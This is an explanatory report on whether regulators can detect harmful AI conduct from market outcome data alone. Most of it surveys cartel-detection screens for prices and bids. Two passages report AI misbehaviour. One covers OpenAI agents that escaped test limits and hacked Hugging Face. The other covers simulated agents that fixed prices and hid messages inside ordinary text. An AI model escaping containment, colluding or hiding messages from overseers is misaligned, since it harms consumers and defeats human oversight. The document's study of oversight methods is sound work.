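# Can Oversight Bodies Detect Harmful AI Behavior from Market-Level Outcome Data Alone?

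## What it means to oversee AI systems from their outcomes

Outcome-only oversight means supervising AI systems from their effects, without seeing their code, weights (the learned numbers that fix how a model behaves) or logs, and without running test queries. The overseer might be a competition authority, a consumer regulator or a safety agency, working from data on prices, bids, trades, complaints and accidents. Competition authorities have long used such data to look for cartels, groups of rival firms that secretly agree to raise prices or share out customers. How well the approach works for AI systems depends mostly on how much of the harm shows up in the data and whether innocent explanations also fit.

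### Why an overseer may have nothing else

Landlords across the United States set rents with software from RealPage. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products took in confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy projections, and used it to recommend rents. Renters could see the rents but not the data or the rules the software applied to it. The department alleges that one rule kept recommendations from falling below a floor based on competitors' figures but let them rise above the matching ceiling. Such a rule would tend to push rents up, but an economist who had only a city's rents would have trouble telling its effect from that of an apartment shortage. The department sued in August 2024, and the settlement it filed in November 2025 lets it inspect the code.

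Personal AI agents raise the same difficulty in a newer form. These programs carry out tasks for a user, which can include finding and paying for a product. Meta launched one, Muse, in the United Kingdom on November 24, 2026. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law there, said in its *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that suppliers of agents will always know far more than their customers about how the product works and what can go wrong. The CMA persuaded Meta to adopt fairer terms and conditions, and it plans to review how Muse works in practice.

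An AI agent's choices will be hard to see from outside. The law firm Ashurst points to "action bundling", in which an agent invisibly takes several legal and commercial steps in one flow. When an agent buys a washing machine, the shop has an order and the bank has a payment, but neither knows which offers the agent passed over. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, warned in its 2026 press release *AI agents* that developers who control which offers appear in an agent's answers could steer demand.

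Companies also guard their methods. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set individual prices and pay. Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that the agency wants to scrutinize what its chair called an "opaque methodology". Customers could already see those prices, but the agency still needed the companies to explain them.

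The FTC can enforce its orders in court, but other overseers are less sure of their powers. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the UK's House of Commons, then wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The CMA and three other British regulators, who work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), also complained to ministers that firms' voluntary engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (*DRCF Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents*, 2026, quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

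A French or British authority that wants logs or code may also have to get them from abroad. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, and the French authority's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* puts their combined share of the global market for AI agents at more than 84 percent. Even an overseer with full powers at home would have too few inspectors to check every installation. Each user decides how much access and autonomy to give an agent, and landlords configure pricing software for their own buildings, so inspecting one installation does not establish how the rest behave.

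### A ladder of access

Access to a system comes in degrees, which the table orders roughly by how far inside the overseer can look.

| Rung | Pricing software | Personal AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate outcomes | Average rents and vacancies in a city | Complaints about agents nationwide |
| Firm-level outcomes | Each landlord's rents and vacancies | Purchases, refunds and complaints for each supplier |
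| The system's own decision records | Inputs, recommended rents, landlords' overrides | Sites visited, offers compared, steps taken |
| Test queries | Recommendations for invented apartments | Answers to invented shopping requests |
| Code and internals | Source code, training data | Weights, training methods |

"Outcome data alone" means aggregate and firm-level outcomes. Firm-level data are much more useful because they let an overseer compare one landlord with another. They link each rent to a landlord but contain no information about the software behind it.

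The middle of this order is not fixed, because an authority can often query a public product long before it obtains the product's logs. The French authority did this in May 2026. According to the trade publication PPC Land, it put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded which websites each agent visited and which it cited. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4 percent of the questions about finding a product and cited it in 1.0 percent of the answers. The authority cautioned that its tests were not statistically significant, but a record of completed purchases would never show this kind of gap between the sites an agent consults and those it cites.

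Writers on AI auditing generally assume more access than outcome data provides. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, the ability to query a system and see its outputs, as the minimum for an informative audit. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need much more than queries. Access to the weights lets them mount stronger attacks and interpret the model more thoroughly, and development records let them design more targeted tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, the lowest of which combines queries to several versions of a model with some nonpublic information.

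By those standards, outcome-only oversight is hardly an audit. But it covers systems as they deal with real customers and competitors, while an auditor's queries cover only the situations the auditor thought of.

### Three instruments

A screen is a statistical test that an overseer runs on many markets or firms to pick out those that deserve investigation. For a price or bid screen, the analyst first works out how prices should differ from competitive ones if rivals have fixed them, then looks for that difference. These screens suit rents and bids for public contracts, but not a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, because that harm does not show up in prices.

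Anomaly detection needs less theory. The analyst works out what normal data look like and searches for departures, whatever their cause. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), a background note for competition officials, describes an anomaly as a pattern that competition cannot explain but collusion might. For shopping agents, an anomaly might be a sudden jump in returned goods. The method can in principle catch harms that nobody had predicted, but the analyst still has to find out what caused the anomaly.

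Incident counts depend on somebody noticing and reporting individual events, such as a crash, a false report to the police, or a purchase the user never wanted. The CMA and its fellow regulators have opened a public form for people to describe their experience with Muse and other agents. To turn such reports into a rate, an overseer must divide them by exposure, the amount of use (miles, conversations, transactions) over which the incidents happened. Two hundred complaints would be far more alarming after a thousand purchases than after ten million.

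### Flags and errors

A positive result from a screen, called a flag, is a reason to look closer but does not establish wrongdoing. A screen can err by flagging a harmless case (a false positive) or missing a harmful one (a false negative). The invented figures below describe an authority's screen of 1,000 markets.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
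| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all screened cases that are harmful, here 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the screen flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10 percent. More than half of the flags, 90 of 170, are wrong. That share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, and it rises as the harm gets rarer.

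A real overseer never sees the whole table. It can find out which of the 170 flagged markets are harmful by investigating them, at some expense. Officials at a 2013 OECD meeting worried particularly about false positives, which waste investigators' time. The overseer doesn't investigate the other 830 markets, so it won't learn of the 20 harmful ones among them unless a customer complains or a conspirator confesses. It can therefore measure its false positives much more easily than its misses.

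### Collusion and the competitive benchmark

Explicit collusion is an agreement between rivals to raise prices, share markets or rig bids. Tacit collusion produces high prices without an agreement, because each rival reacts to the others. Suppose two gas stations face each other across a road. If the owners agree on a price by phone, they collude explicitly. If each has instead learned that the other matches every price cut within the hour, both may keep prices high without communicating, because a cut would gain them nothing. Customers pay the same in both cases, but explicit collusion is illegal in most places, while the OECD notes that tacit collusion is legal in most jurisdictions. Prices that move together may result from either kind of collusion or from coincidence.

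Economists call a price supracompetitive when it is above the level that competition would produce. Nobody observes that level, so an overseer has to estimate it from costs, earlier years, or similar markets elsewhere. Screens compare the data with this estimate, called the competitive benchmark. A poor benchmark can hide supracompetitive prices. For example, if landlords in the comparison city use the same pricing software, both cities may have inflated rents, and the difference between them will look small.

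### Four questions in the word "detect"

The claim that an overseer could "detect" harmful AI behavior combines four separate questions: whether harm occurred, whether an AI system caused it, which system it was, and whether the conduct was unlawful or misaligned. Outcome data provide evidence on all four, but much more on some than on others.

Outcome data are most useful for determining whether harm occurred. With a decent benchmark, an overseer can tell from rents whether tenants are overpaying. An overseer who knows what a product cost elsewhere that day can work out whether a shopping agent's users paid too much.

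Tracing the excess to software is harder. Rents might exceed the benchmark because the benchmark is wrong, or because landlords conspired without the software. Comparing buildings before and after they adopted the software might work fairly well, but it requires the adoption dates, which rental listings do not include.

Identifying the system responsible is even harder. RealPage sells three products, one of which relies on data that landlords enter themselves. An agent's developer may build on another company's model, so a bad purchase could result from a fault in the model, the agent or the shop's product data. The French authority points out that when people buy through an agent, the shop can no longer see what they did before buying. A few agent suppliers will hold some of the data that an overseer could once have obtained from thousands of shops.

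"Unlawful" and "misaligned" mean different things. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. An agent that steers buyers toward whoever pays its supplier a commission may break consumer law even if it is doing exactly what the supplier designed it to do. An agent that books a nonrefundable room because it misread the request has failed its user, perhaps without anyone breaking a law.

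Outcomes rarely settle the legal question, because the law often depends on facts that prices do not reveal. In July 2026 a US appeals court revived a private suit that accuses Atlantic City hotels of using a common pricing platform to keep room rates up. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the court relied on allegations that the hotels gave the platform current nonpublic data, that each understood its competitors were doing the same, and that they followed the platform's recommendations at a very high rate. Decision records could establish how often a hotel followed a recommendation, but evidence of what the hotels understood about one another would have to come from documents and witnesses.

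Misalignment is similarly hard to judge from outcomes. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) summarizes a paper in which the British regulators describe AI agents that, in simulations, fixed prices and hid messages inside ordinary text. Agents that coordinate through hidden messages could arrive at the same prices as agents that have only learned to follow one another, so an overseer with only the price series could not tell the two apart.

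### Why cartel screening is the precedent to study

Oversight bodies have little experience so far in detecting harmful AI behavior from outcome data. The closest practice with a long record is cartel screening. The OECD traces the academic literature on screening back to the early 1990s, and by 2016, 15 of 27 competition authorities in one survey did some screening. South Korea's authority used its bid-rigging screen to investigate and impose sanctions in 16 cases between 2007 and 2021.

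When a court convicts a cartel, researchers learn which firms took part, when and how, so they can also test whether a screen run on the old data would have flagged it. In August 2026, Morrison Foerster reports, an Oklahoma jury convicted an erosion-control company and two individuals of rigging bids. The indictment dates the conspiracy from September 2017 to April 2023, and evidence at trial showed that the competitors divided contracts by region and submitted deliberately high bids or none. Few AI harms are documented this precisely. The record is biased toward cartels that were caught, though, and those may be the clumsier ones.

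Cartels also try to hide their conduct, which makes them a better guide to uncooperative AI developers than equipment failures, which involve no concealment. The OECD thinks cartels may already be adapting to the published screens, so many authorities don't disclose which screens they use. Those that do announce a screen rarely give its success rate. As a result, nobody outside the agencies can say how often screening works, even in this field, which is the best documented.

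## How price and bid screens work

An authority looking for cartels can screen markets by their structure or by firms' conduct. A structural screen identifies markets with traits that make collusion easier, such as few sellers, near-identical products, steady demand and spare capacity. The OECD also lists high barriers to entry, prices that rivals can observe, and shared owners or directors. A behavioral screen identifies markets in which prices, bids or market shares already look collusive. For rental software, a structural screen might list the cities where most large landlords use the same product, while a behavioral screen might list the cities where rents no longer rise and fall with costs.

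In *Detecting Cartels*, the economist Joseph Harrington (2004) prefers behavioral screens to structural ones. A structural screen would certainly flag a market that is ideal for a cartel, with two firms, identical products, stable demand and no large buyers. But collusion is rare in most economies, so Harrington expects that most such markets have no cartel and that most of the flags would be wrong. He allows that the Netherlands may be an exception. He had heard that the Dutch authority used structural methods to uncover collusion in the shrimp industry, but also that the country might be full of cartels, in which case more of the flags would be right.

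Harrington later wrote a guide to screening, *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* (2022), with David Imhof, an economist at the Swiss Competition Commission. They write that economists still know too little about why cartels form in some markets and not in others that look the same. They suggest using a structural screen to narrow down which markets to examine, then a behavioral screen to look for cartels in those markets.

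Harrington says screens are deliberately crude because controlling for costs, demand and other influences on prices takes too much work to do for every market. Harrington and Imhof sort what a behavioral screen can find into collusive markers, structural breaks and anomalies.

### Collusive markers

A collusive marker is a pattern that fits collusion better than competition, the most obvious being a high price. The analyst measures how far the price of the same product in each of several places lies above the average, though local costs can produce the same gap. The US Federal Trade Commission has long monitored gasoline prices in this way. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) reports that the unusual prices the agency found were mostly short-lived or had an obvious cause, such as a broken pipeline.

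The path of prices over time can also be a marker of collusion. Citric acid prices fell steeply before the firms formed their cartel and climbed gradually afterward. The fall may have driven the firms to collude. A slump in demand followed by a recovery would produce the same pattern, though Harrington and Imhof think an investigator could easily find a cause that large.

Prices that hardly move are a less obvious marker of collusion. A competitive firm changes its price whenever a change in cost or demand makes that profitable, but a cartel member has to coordinate with the others first, which takes time and could upset the agreement. Cartels may also pass on only part of a cost change to avoid making customers suspicious. Analysts measure price stability with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of prices divided by their mean. Collusion lowers the standard deviation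 and raises the mean, so the ratio should fall.

Abrantes-Metz and her colleagues took the idea from a cartel that sold frozen seafood to a US military purchasing office in Philadelphia and collapsed in 1988 after reports of an investigation. For one product, frozen perch, they had both the price the office paid and a good measure of the sellers' costs, the price of fresh perch. They compared these prices, in dollars per pound, before and after the collapse, leaving out a short transition around it.

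| | Cartel years | After the collapse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price: mean | 3.544 | 2.970 | −16% |
| Price: standard deviation | 0.078 | 0.283 | +263% |
| Price: coefficient of variation | 0.022 | 0.095 | +332% |
| Cost: mean | 0.722 | 0.771 | +7% |
| Cost: standard deviation | 0.114 | 0.173 | +52% |
| Cost: coefficient of variation | 0.158 | 0.224 | +42% |

During the cartel, the standard deviation of the price was about 2 percent of its mean (0.078 divided by 3.544). After the collapse, it was almost 10 percent. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, more than quadrupled for the price but rose by less than half for costs, so costs can account for only a small part of the change. Nearly all of the increase for the price came from a higher standard deviation, since the mean fell by just 16 percent. During the cartel, the price also varied less in cents than the cost of the fish,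 with a standard deviation of 7.8 cents against 11.4 cents for fresh perch. After the collapse, the price varied more than the cost.

This is strong evidence about one cartel. To test the marker as a screen, the researchers applied it to 279 gasoline stations in and around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002. They looked for clusters of neighboring stations with high average prices and little variation, and found none. The steadiest station's coefficient of variation was about two-thirds of the most variable station's, a small difference compared with the one in perch prices. They conceded that either the stations were competing or the screen had missed pockets of collusion.

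Steady prices may also have innocent causes. Oil companies run some stations themselves and set their prices centrally, and one hypothesis in the Louisville study was that those prices might vary less than prices chosen by local owners. A seller with long contracts or unusually stable costs could also have steady prices.

Low price variation may be a less reliable marker of collusion when AI systems set prices. Cartel prices stay stable largely because changes are hard to coordinate. If competitors all follow one pricing program, it can change all their prices overnight, so collusive prices could vary as much as competitive ones.

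### Structural breaks

The researchers who studied the perch data knew when the cartel had ended. An analyst who does not know the date can look for a structural break, which is an abrupt change in the process that generates prices. A break can affect the average price, how much prices vary, or how they respond to costs. The analyst needs a long series of prices or bids, preferably with costs. A common method is to fit one statistical model to the whole series, then split the series at each possible date and check whether separate models for the two parts fit much better.

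The pattern of prices can change abruptly when a cartel forms, collapses, or temporarily breaks down. Harrington and Imhof think the collapse is the easiest of these to detect. Firms that have just agreed to collude can raise prices slowly to avoid attention, but once the agreement collapses, nobody is managing prices.

In Mexico, suppliers of generic drugs colluded in tenders held by the country's largest public health provider. The prices it paid for insulin and calcium were high and steady from one tender to the next. When the collusion ended, they suddenly became much lower and more variable. Harrington and Imhof say that a plain graph is enough to justify an investigation. A large new supplier or a lasting fall in ingredient costs could also have suddenly lowered a price. But cheaper ingredients for insulin would not explain a fall in the price of calcium, so it helps to compare products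 that have the same sellers but unrelated costs.

Temporary breakdowns in collusion can also show up in bid data. In Japan, local governments that bought road paving set both a maximum and a minimum bid for each contract. In 123 of 139 tenders, the winning bid was between 91 and 95 percent of the maximum. In the other 16, it equaled the minimum, which in those tenders was below 85 percent of the maximum. A cartel had occasionally switched to competition, either because its members could not agree or because an outsider had turned up. Two clusters of winning bids might also appear if there were two kinds of contract and one attracted many more qualified bidders. An investigator could test that by comparing the 16 contracts won at the minimum with the rest.

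### Anomalies

Analysts know roughly what to look for when they screen for markers and breaks, but they may not expect an anomaly, which is a pattern that competition cannot explain.

The best-known case comes from the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers called market makers each quote a price at which they will buy a share and a higher one at which they will sell. In the early 1990s they quoted in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that dealers avoided quotes ending in odd eighths (one-eighth, three-eighths, five-eighths or seven-eighths). The statistic is the share of quotes that end in odd eighths, which would be about half if dealers had no preference. Using only even eighths doubles the smallest possible gap between the buying and selling prices, from 12.5 cents to 25. Harrington and Imhof describe the habit as a simple rule for supporting higher margins.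 Some avoidance of odd eighths would be innocent, though, because people like round numbers.

Some Ohio dairies bid less to supply school milk to districts farther from their plants, although the milk cost more to deliver. They were colluding in tenders close to home and competing with outsiders farther away. An analyst who measures only distance could misread such bids, because a distant district may be cheap to serve if a dairy's trucks already pass through it.

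An odd bidding pattern is not always a sign of collusion. In the 1970s the US Department of Justice set up a unit to investigate government tenders in which firms had submitted identical bids. According to Abrantes-Metz and her colleagues, the unit found no conspiracies in six years.

### Distances between bids

Tenders for public contracts give an analyst more data than shop prices do, because officials often publish the losing bids too. When firms rig a tender, they usually choose the winner beforehand, and the others submit cover bids, which are high enough to lose but make the tender look competitive. Imhof (2017) studied a Swiss cartel and described how this changes the bids. The bids as a whole bunch together, so their coefficient of variation falls. (Here the coefficient measures the spread of bids within a tender, whereas for perch it measured changes in a price over time.) The gap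 between the lowest and second-lowest bids widens because the losers want to be sure of losing, while the gaps among the losing bids shrink.

Two statistics capture that lopsided shape. Let b₁ be the lowest bid and b₂ the second lowest:

relative distance = (b₂ − b₁) ÷ (standard deviation of the losing bids)

normalized distance = (b₂ − b₁) ÷ (average gap between neighboring bids)

Harrington and Imhof give the example of a rigged Swiss tender with six bids. The winning bid was 36,800 francs below the second-lowest, while the gaps between neighboring losing bids ranged from 3,561 to 6,141 francs. Dividing the 36,800-franc gap by the standard deviation of the losing bids, about 7,400 francs, gives a relative distance of 4.97. Dividing it by the average of all five gaps, about 11,050 francs, gives a normalized distance of 3.33.

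For a neutral comparison, six evenly spaced bids would have a normalized distance of exactly 1 and a relative distance of about 0.63. The normalized distance of six bids cannot exceed 5, which it reaches when all the losing bids are identical. The relative distance has no upper limit and becomes very large when the losing bids are nearly identical.

A single tender with one low bid and a cluster of higher ones is weak evidence of collusion. A paving firm with its own asphalt plant beside the road might underbid everyone by a wide margin without colluding, and the losing bids might be close together because those firms all got quotes from the same suppliers. Harrington and Imhof would be more suspicious if the pattern recurred while the firms took turns winning, because a firm with a real cost advantage would tend to win the same sort of job each time.

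Bidders outside the cartel can also obscure the pattern. If five cartel members bid alongside one honest firm, that firm's bid may fall anywhere and distort the statistics for the whole tender. Analysts can get around this by computing the statistics for every possible group of three bidders. Six bidders make 20 such groups, and ten of them leave out the honest firm, so half still show the cartel's pattern. The Swiss authority's researchers also use machine-learning models that combine many of these statistics.

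### Independence and exchangeability

Bid distances do not account for firms' costs, but the method in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) does. Bajari and Ye assume that each bidder knows its own costs but knows only what everyone can observe about its rivals' costs, such as how far each firm is from the job. From this they derive two properties that competitive bids must have.

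One property of competitive bids is conditional independence. After the analyst controls for everything all the firms could observe, the remaining variation in one firm's bids should be unrelated to the remaining variation in another's. Cover bids violate this because the firm that has agreed to lose bases its bid on the winner's.

The other condition is exchangeability, which means that bids should depend on the firms' costs and not on which firms are bidding. If two firms swapped locations and workloads, they should also swap bids. A firm that normally bids low when a rival is close to the job should do so whichever rival it is, but a cartel member may not if the rival is in the same cartel.

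To run the tests, Bajari and Ye collected bids for 138 contracts to seal road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998. They divided each bid by the engineers' estimate of the project's cost. Then they estimated how this ratio depended on the firm's distance from the project, how much of its capacity was already in use, how much work it did in that state, and how close and how busy its rivals were. The residual is the part of each bid's ratio that these factors did not explain.

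Bajari and Ye tested for independence by checking whether two firms' residuals were correlated. Harrington reports that 23 pairs among the 11 largest firms had met often enough to test, and that four pairs failed at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce about one failure in 23 such tests. Three of the four pairs met at most two or three times a year, too seldom to make collusion worthwhile, so only firms 2 and 4 remained suspect. Bajari and Ye tested for exchangeability by checking whether the same factors affected each firm's bids to the same degree. Only firms 2 and 5 failed that test. The owners of firms 2, 4 and 5 had all previously received penalties for bid rigging in this market.

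Despite that record, Bajari and Ye concluded that the firms were probably competing. They had asked two leading owner-operators in the industry what profit margins were normal. The models in which firms 2 and 4 or firms 2 and 5 colluded implied margins far above the experts' figures, and the competitive model had a probability close to 1. Bajari and Ye do not treat this as definitive proof. The result relies heavily on the beliefs of two people who earned their living in the industry, but it shows that evidence about costs can change how a flag is interpreted.

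Both tests can falsely suggest collusion if the bidders know something about costs that the analyst does not. If two firms notice that a road is in terrible condition, both will bid high, and their residuals will rise together without any agreement. Bajari and Ye acknowledge that a clever cartel could pass both tests. For example, if every member added 10 percent to its competitive bid, the bids would remain independent and exchangeable.

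### Missing bids

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, designed tests that assume much less about what bidders know. They began with an odd pattern in two sets of Japanese public works auctions, about 7,100 held by cities and 78,000 by a national ministry. For each bid, Chassang and colleagues calculated the margin of victory or defeat:

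Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) ÷ reserve price

The reserve price is the most the buyer will pay. The margin is negative for a winning bid and positive for a losing one. Many bids lost by around 2 percent, but surprisingly few won or lost by almost nothing. A graph of all the margins therefore dips at zero, where one would expect many near-ties. These absent near-ties are called "missing bids."

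A competitive bidder would not leave that gap. If a firm usually wins with room to spare, it could bid slightly more, win the same contracts and earn more from each. Suppose a firm has cost *c* and wins with probability *D*(*b*) if it bids *b*. Its expected profit is (*b* − *c*) × *D*(*b*). If *b* is its best bid, any higher bid *b′* must do no better:

(*b* − *c*) × *D*(*b*) ≥ (*b′* − *c*) × *D*(*b′*)

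Rearranging gives:

*b* × *D*(*b*) − *b′* × *D*(*b′*) ≥ *c* × [*D*(*b*) − *D*(*b′*)]

The right side cannot be negative, because costs are never negative and a higher bid never improves the chance of winning. So *b* × *D*(*b*) must be at least as large as *b′* × *D*(*b′*), which means that a higher bid must not raise expected revenue. The analyst can check this without knowing the firm's cost. For example, a firm that has won 100 auctions should lose at least one of them if it raises all its bids by 1 percent. If it would lose none, its bids were too low to be competitive.

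The gap keeps the other cartel members from accidentally beating the chosen winner. The winner tells them what it plans to bid, and they bid well above that figure. In related work, the same researchers suggest that the gap may also be partly a response to authorities that look for nearly tied bids.

The analyst cannot observe what a bidder believed about its chances, but can estimate the average belief from many past auctions, provided that bidders learn the results as they go along. The analyst can fairly use all the auctions in a city, but not just those a firm won, because the firm would then seem to have been certain of winning.

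For example, before October 2009, bidders in the city of Tsuchiura could have raised their bids by 0.08 percent with almost no effect on their chances of winning. From this the researchers calculate, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 87 percent of the bids were competitive. A 2 percent cut would have raised the average chance of winning from 22.6 to 66.2 percent. High costs could explain why firms did not cut their bids, but would make it even harder to explain why they did not raise them. When the researchers consider both changes together and assume that firms bid at least 2.5 percent above their costs, they find that at most 40 percent of the bids were competitive.

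Tsuchiura is a favorable example, chosen partly because there was other evidence of collusion there. In the full data, the test based only on raising bids detects very little, because honest auctions fill in part of the gap. Considering small bid cuts reveals more, but only if the analyst assumes a minimum markup.

The researchers also considered innocent explanations for the gap. It is much weaker among low bids, but if it came from firms bidding in round amounts, it should appear at all price levels. Renegotiation after the auction could make the original bid matter less, but these contracts tie any later payment to that bid. Random mistakes would fill the gap rather than create it. A firm short of capacity has higher costs, which gives it even more reason to raise its bid.

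Evidence from investigations also points to collusion. Japan's competition authority accused four groups of firms in the national data of rigging bids. The gap disappeared in three of the groups after the investigation began, but remained in the fourth, makers of prestressed concrete. Those firms initially denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

Firms can fail the test without colluding, for instance if they consistently misjudge their rivals. The test also cannot distinguish tacit from explicit collusion.

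### Close contests

Near-ties between bids are useful even when they are common. Many authorities treat it as a warning sign when firms take turns winning or the same firm keeps its contract year after year. Chassang and Kawai (2025) point out in *Collusion in Public Procurement* that both patterns can be innocent. A firm that has just won a lot of work may have higher costs for the next job, and a firm near the site may always be the cheapest.

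To distinguish collusion from a cost advantage, the two economists and their colleagues look only at auctions where the two lowest bids were very close. Under competition, either bidder could have won, so narrow winners and narrow losers should be alike. In the Ohio milk auctions outside Cincinnati, roughly half of each group had held the contract before. Around Cincinnati, where the dairies colluded, about three-quarters or more of the narrow winners had held it, compared with about a fifth of the narrow losers. A real cost advantage would help the existing supplier win more often, but it would not create such a large difference between bidders who were almost tied.

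Another test uses Japanese auctions in which the reserve price is secret and everyone bids again if all the bids exceed it. If the firms are competing and two are nearly tied in the first round, the runner-up should have close to an even chance of being lowest in the second. But the firm that was lowest in the first round stayed lowest more than 95 percent of the time, however close the first-round bids were, while the second- and third-placed firms traded places about half the time. One would expect this pattern if the winner had been chosen in advance and the order of the other firms didn't matter.

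### What every screen assumes

All of these screens need a competitive benchmark. For perch, it was the same market after the cartel collapsed, and for the milk auctions, it was the districts outside Cincinnati. Bajari and Ye built theirs from a model of costs. The missing-bids test assumes only that a competitive firm does not pass up easy profit. The Louisville study had the weakest benchmark, since the researchers had to judge gasoline stations by the behavior of a seafood cartel. They wrote that they would ideally have studied the collapse of a gasoline cartel. Because they were looking for stations that differed from the rest, they could also have missed a conspiracy covering the whole city.

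Screens also need usable data on prices or bids, and often on costs or demand. The OECD warns that even a well-designed screen fails if the data are defective or incomplete. In Louisville, the database recorded a station's price only on days when a driver paid there with a certain type of company card. No station had a complete series, so the researchers had to estimate the missing prices statistically. For bid screens, if an authority publishes only the winning bid, nobody can calculate the gap between it and the runner-up.

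Finally, the conduct must change something recorded in the data. A search for structural breaks will find nothing if a cartel formed before the data begin and is still running when they end. Statistics on losing bids do not help if the cartel's designated losers don't bid. Harrington and Imhof argue that a cartel cannot hide completely because it has to raise prices to profit. That reasoning applies only to harm done through prices. A shopping agent could pass its users' home addresses to a retailer without changing any price or bid.

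## How accurate the screens have been

To test a screen on an old cartel case, researchers treat tenders from the cartel's years as rigged and tenders from before or after as honest, then check how many the screen sorts correctly.

Most of the screens tested this way use machine learning. An algorithm works out from the known tenders which combination of statistics best separates rigged from honest ones, so the analyst no longer has to decide how low a coefficient of variation looks suspicious. The algorithm then gives each new tender a probability of collusion and flags those above a threshold, often 50 percent. An authority that worries more about false positives can raise the threshold, but it will then miss more cartels.

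### Tests within one country

Martin Huber and David Imhof tried this in 2019 on 584 Swiss tenders, and their algorithms classified 84 percent of them correctly. The most informative statistics were the normalized distance and the coefficient of variation. Harrington and Imhof describe the usual procedure, in which researchers train the algorithm on a random part of the data, perhaps three-quarters, test it on the rest, and average the results over many random splits.

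This was a fairly easy test. Every bidder in the rigged tenders belonged to the cartel, so no honest bids obscured the pattern. Because the data were split randomly, the algorithm was also trained on some of a cartel's tenders and tested on others involving the same firms.

Collusion is much harder to recognize when only some of the bidders belong to the cartel. Imhof, Viklund and Huber report in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) that accuracy fell to between 61 and 77 percent when Hannes Wallimann and colleagues applied the same methods to such cartels. Wallimann's team responded by computing each statistic for every group of three or four bidders and giving the algorithm that statistic's minimum, maximum, mean and median across the groups.

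To see how much this helped, the team added simulated honest bids to tenders from a cartel in the canton of Ticino that had included every bidder. With five honest bids per tender, the group statistics raised accuracy from 76 to 86 percent. In data from two Swiss investigations of cartels that faced real outside bidders, the gain was smaller, between 3 and 7.5 percentage points, but it still removed about a quarter of the errors.

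Another approach is to classify groups of firms. Imhof and Wallimann took three firms at a time and used every tender in which all three had bid to judge whether they were colluding. They classified about 90 percent of trios correctly in Switzerland and Italy, and 94 percent in Japan. This is more useful to an investigator than a list of suspicious tenders because it points to particular firms.

Screens have also performed well outside construction. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Proz and Huber, 2025) examines two Italian cases in which power producers held back supply. In Campania in 2010, the owners of four generating units priced themselves out of the day-ahead market on Sundays and holidays. The grid operator then had to start at least one of the units at short notice, at prices averaging two and a half times the day-ahead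 price, and the owners took turns supplying the power.

Proz and Huber first looked only at the offers of those four units, which left 37 distinct tenders. The usual bid statistics classified 61 percent of them correctly. Adding statistics on the amount of power that producers had offered the day before raised that to 79 percent. With a larger sample that included other producers in the zone, accuracy exceeded 99 percent. Because all the data came from two cases, Proz and Huber warn that their algorithms may have overfitted, learning the quirks of the sample instead of general signs of collusion.

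In the other case, in Brindisi in 2016, one producer withheld power on its own initiative and another followed, without any known communication, so the authority did not charge them with collusion. The screen identified the months when the two were withholding power with 98 percent accuracy. That is useful, but an investigator could not have used the result to determine whether they had an agreement.

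### Moving a screen to another market

An authority searching for unknown cartels rarely has a proven case from the same market, so it has to train its screen on data from other markets, where normal bids may look different. Among the trios that Imhof and Wallimann studied, the typical coefficient of variation was 3.4 percent for colluding Swiss firms and 6.8 percent for competing ones. In Italy the figures were 10.1 and 30.7 percent, and in Japan 1.1 and 3.2 percent. Collusion brought bids closer together in all three countries, but bids from colluding Italian firms were still more spread out than bids from competing Swiss firms. A cutoff based on the Swiss data would have missed the Italian cartels and flagged honest firms in Japan.

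Huber, Imhof and the economist Rieko Ishii trained algorithms on Swiss tenders and tested them on Japanese ones, then did the reverse. A random forest, a common type of algorithm, classified only 57 to 62 percent of tenders correctly, not much better than a coin toss. A weighted combination of several algorithms classified 82 to 87 percent correctly. Subtracting each country's average from its statistics improved the results, because the algorithm could then identify tenders that were unusual for their country.

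Imhof and colleagues ran the broadest of these bid-level tests, with data on 13 markets in seven countries. They used a graph attention network, an algorithm that judges each tender partly by related tenders. It links tenders that have bidders in common, and the strength of each link depends on

(firms that bid in both tenders ÷ firms that bid in either) × e^(−(time between the tenders)² ÷ λ)

The algorithm learns the constant λ, which sets how quickly links fade with time. Suppose two tenders on the same day each had four bidders and shared three of them. Three firms bid in both tenders and five bid in at least one, so the expression equals 0.6. If the tenders were a year apart, the same overlap would count for less. The network then combines each tender's bid statistics with those of its neighbors, giving more weight to stronger links. It does this twice before classifying the tender. If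 a cartel member botches one cover bid, the network can still detect the collusion from the cartel's other tenders.

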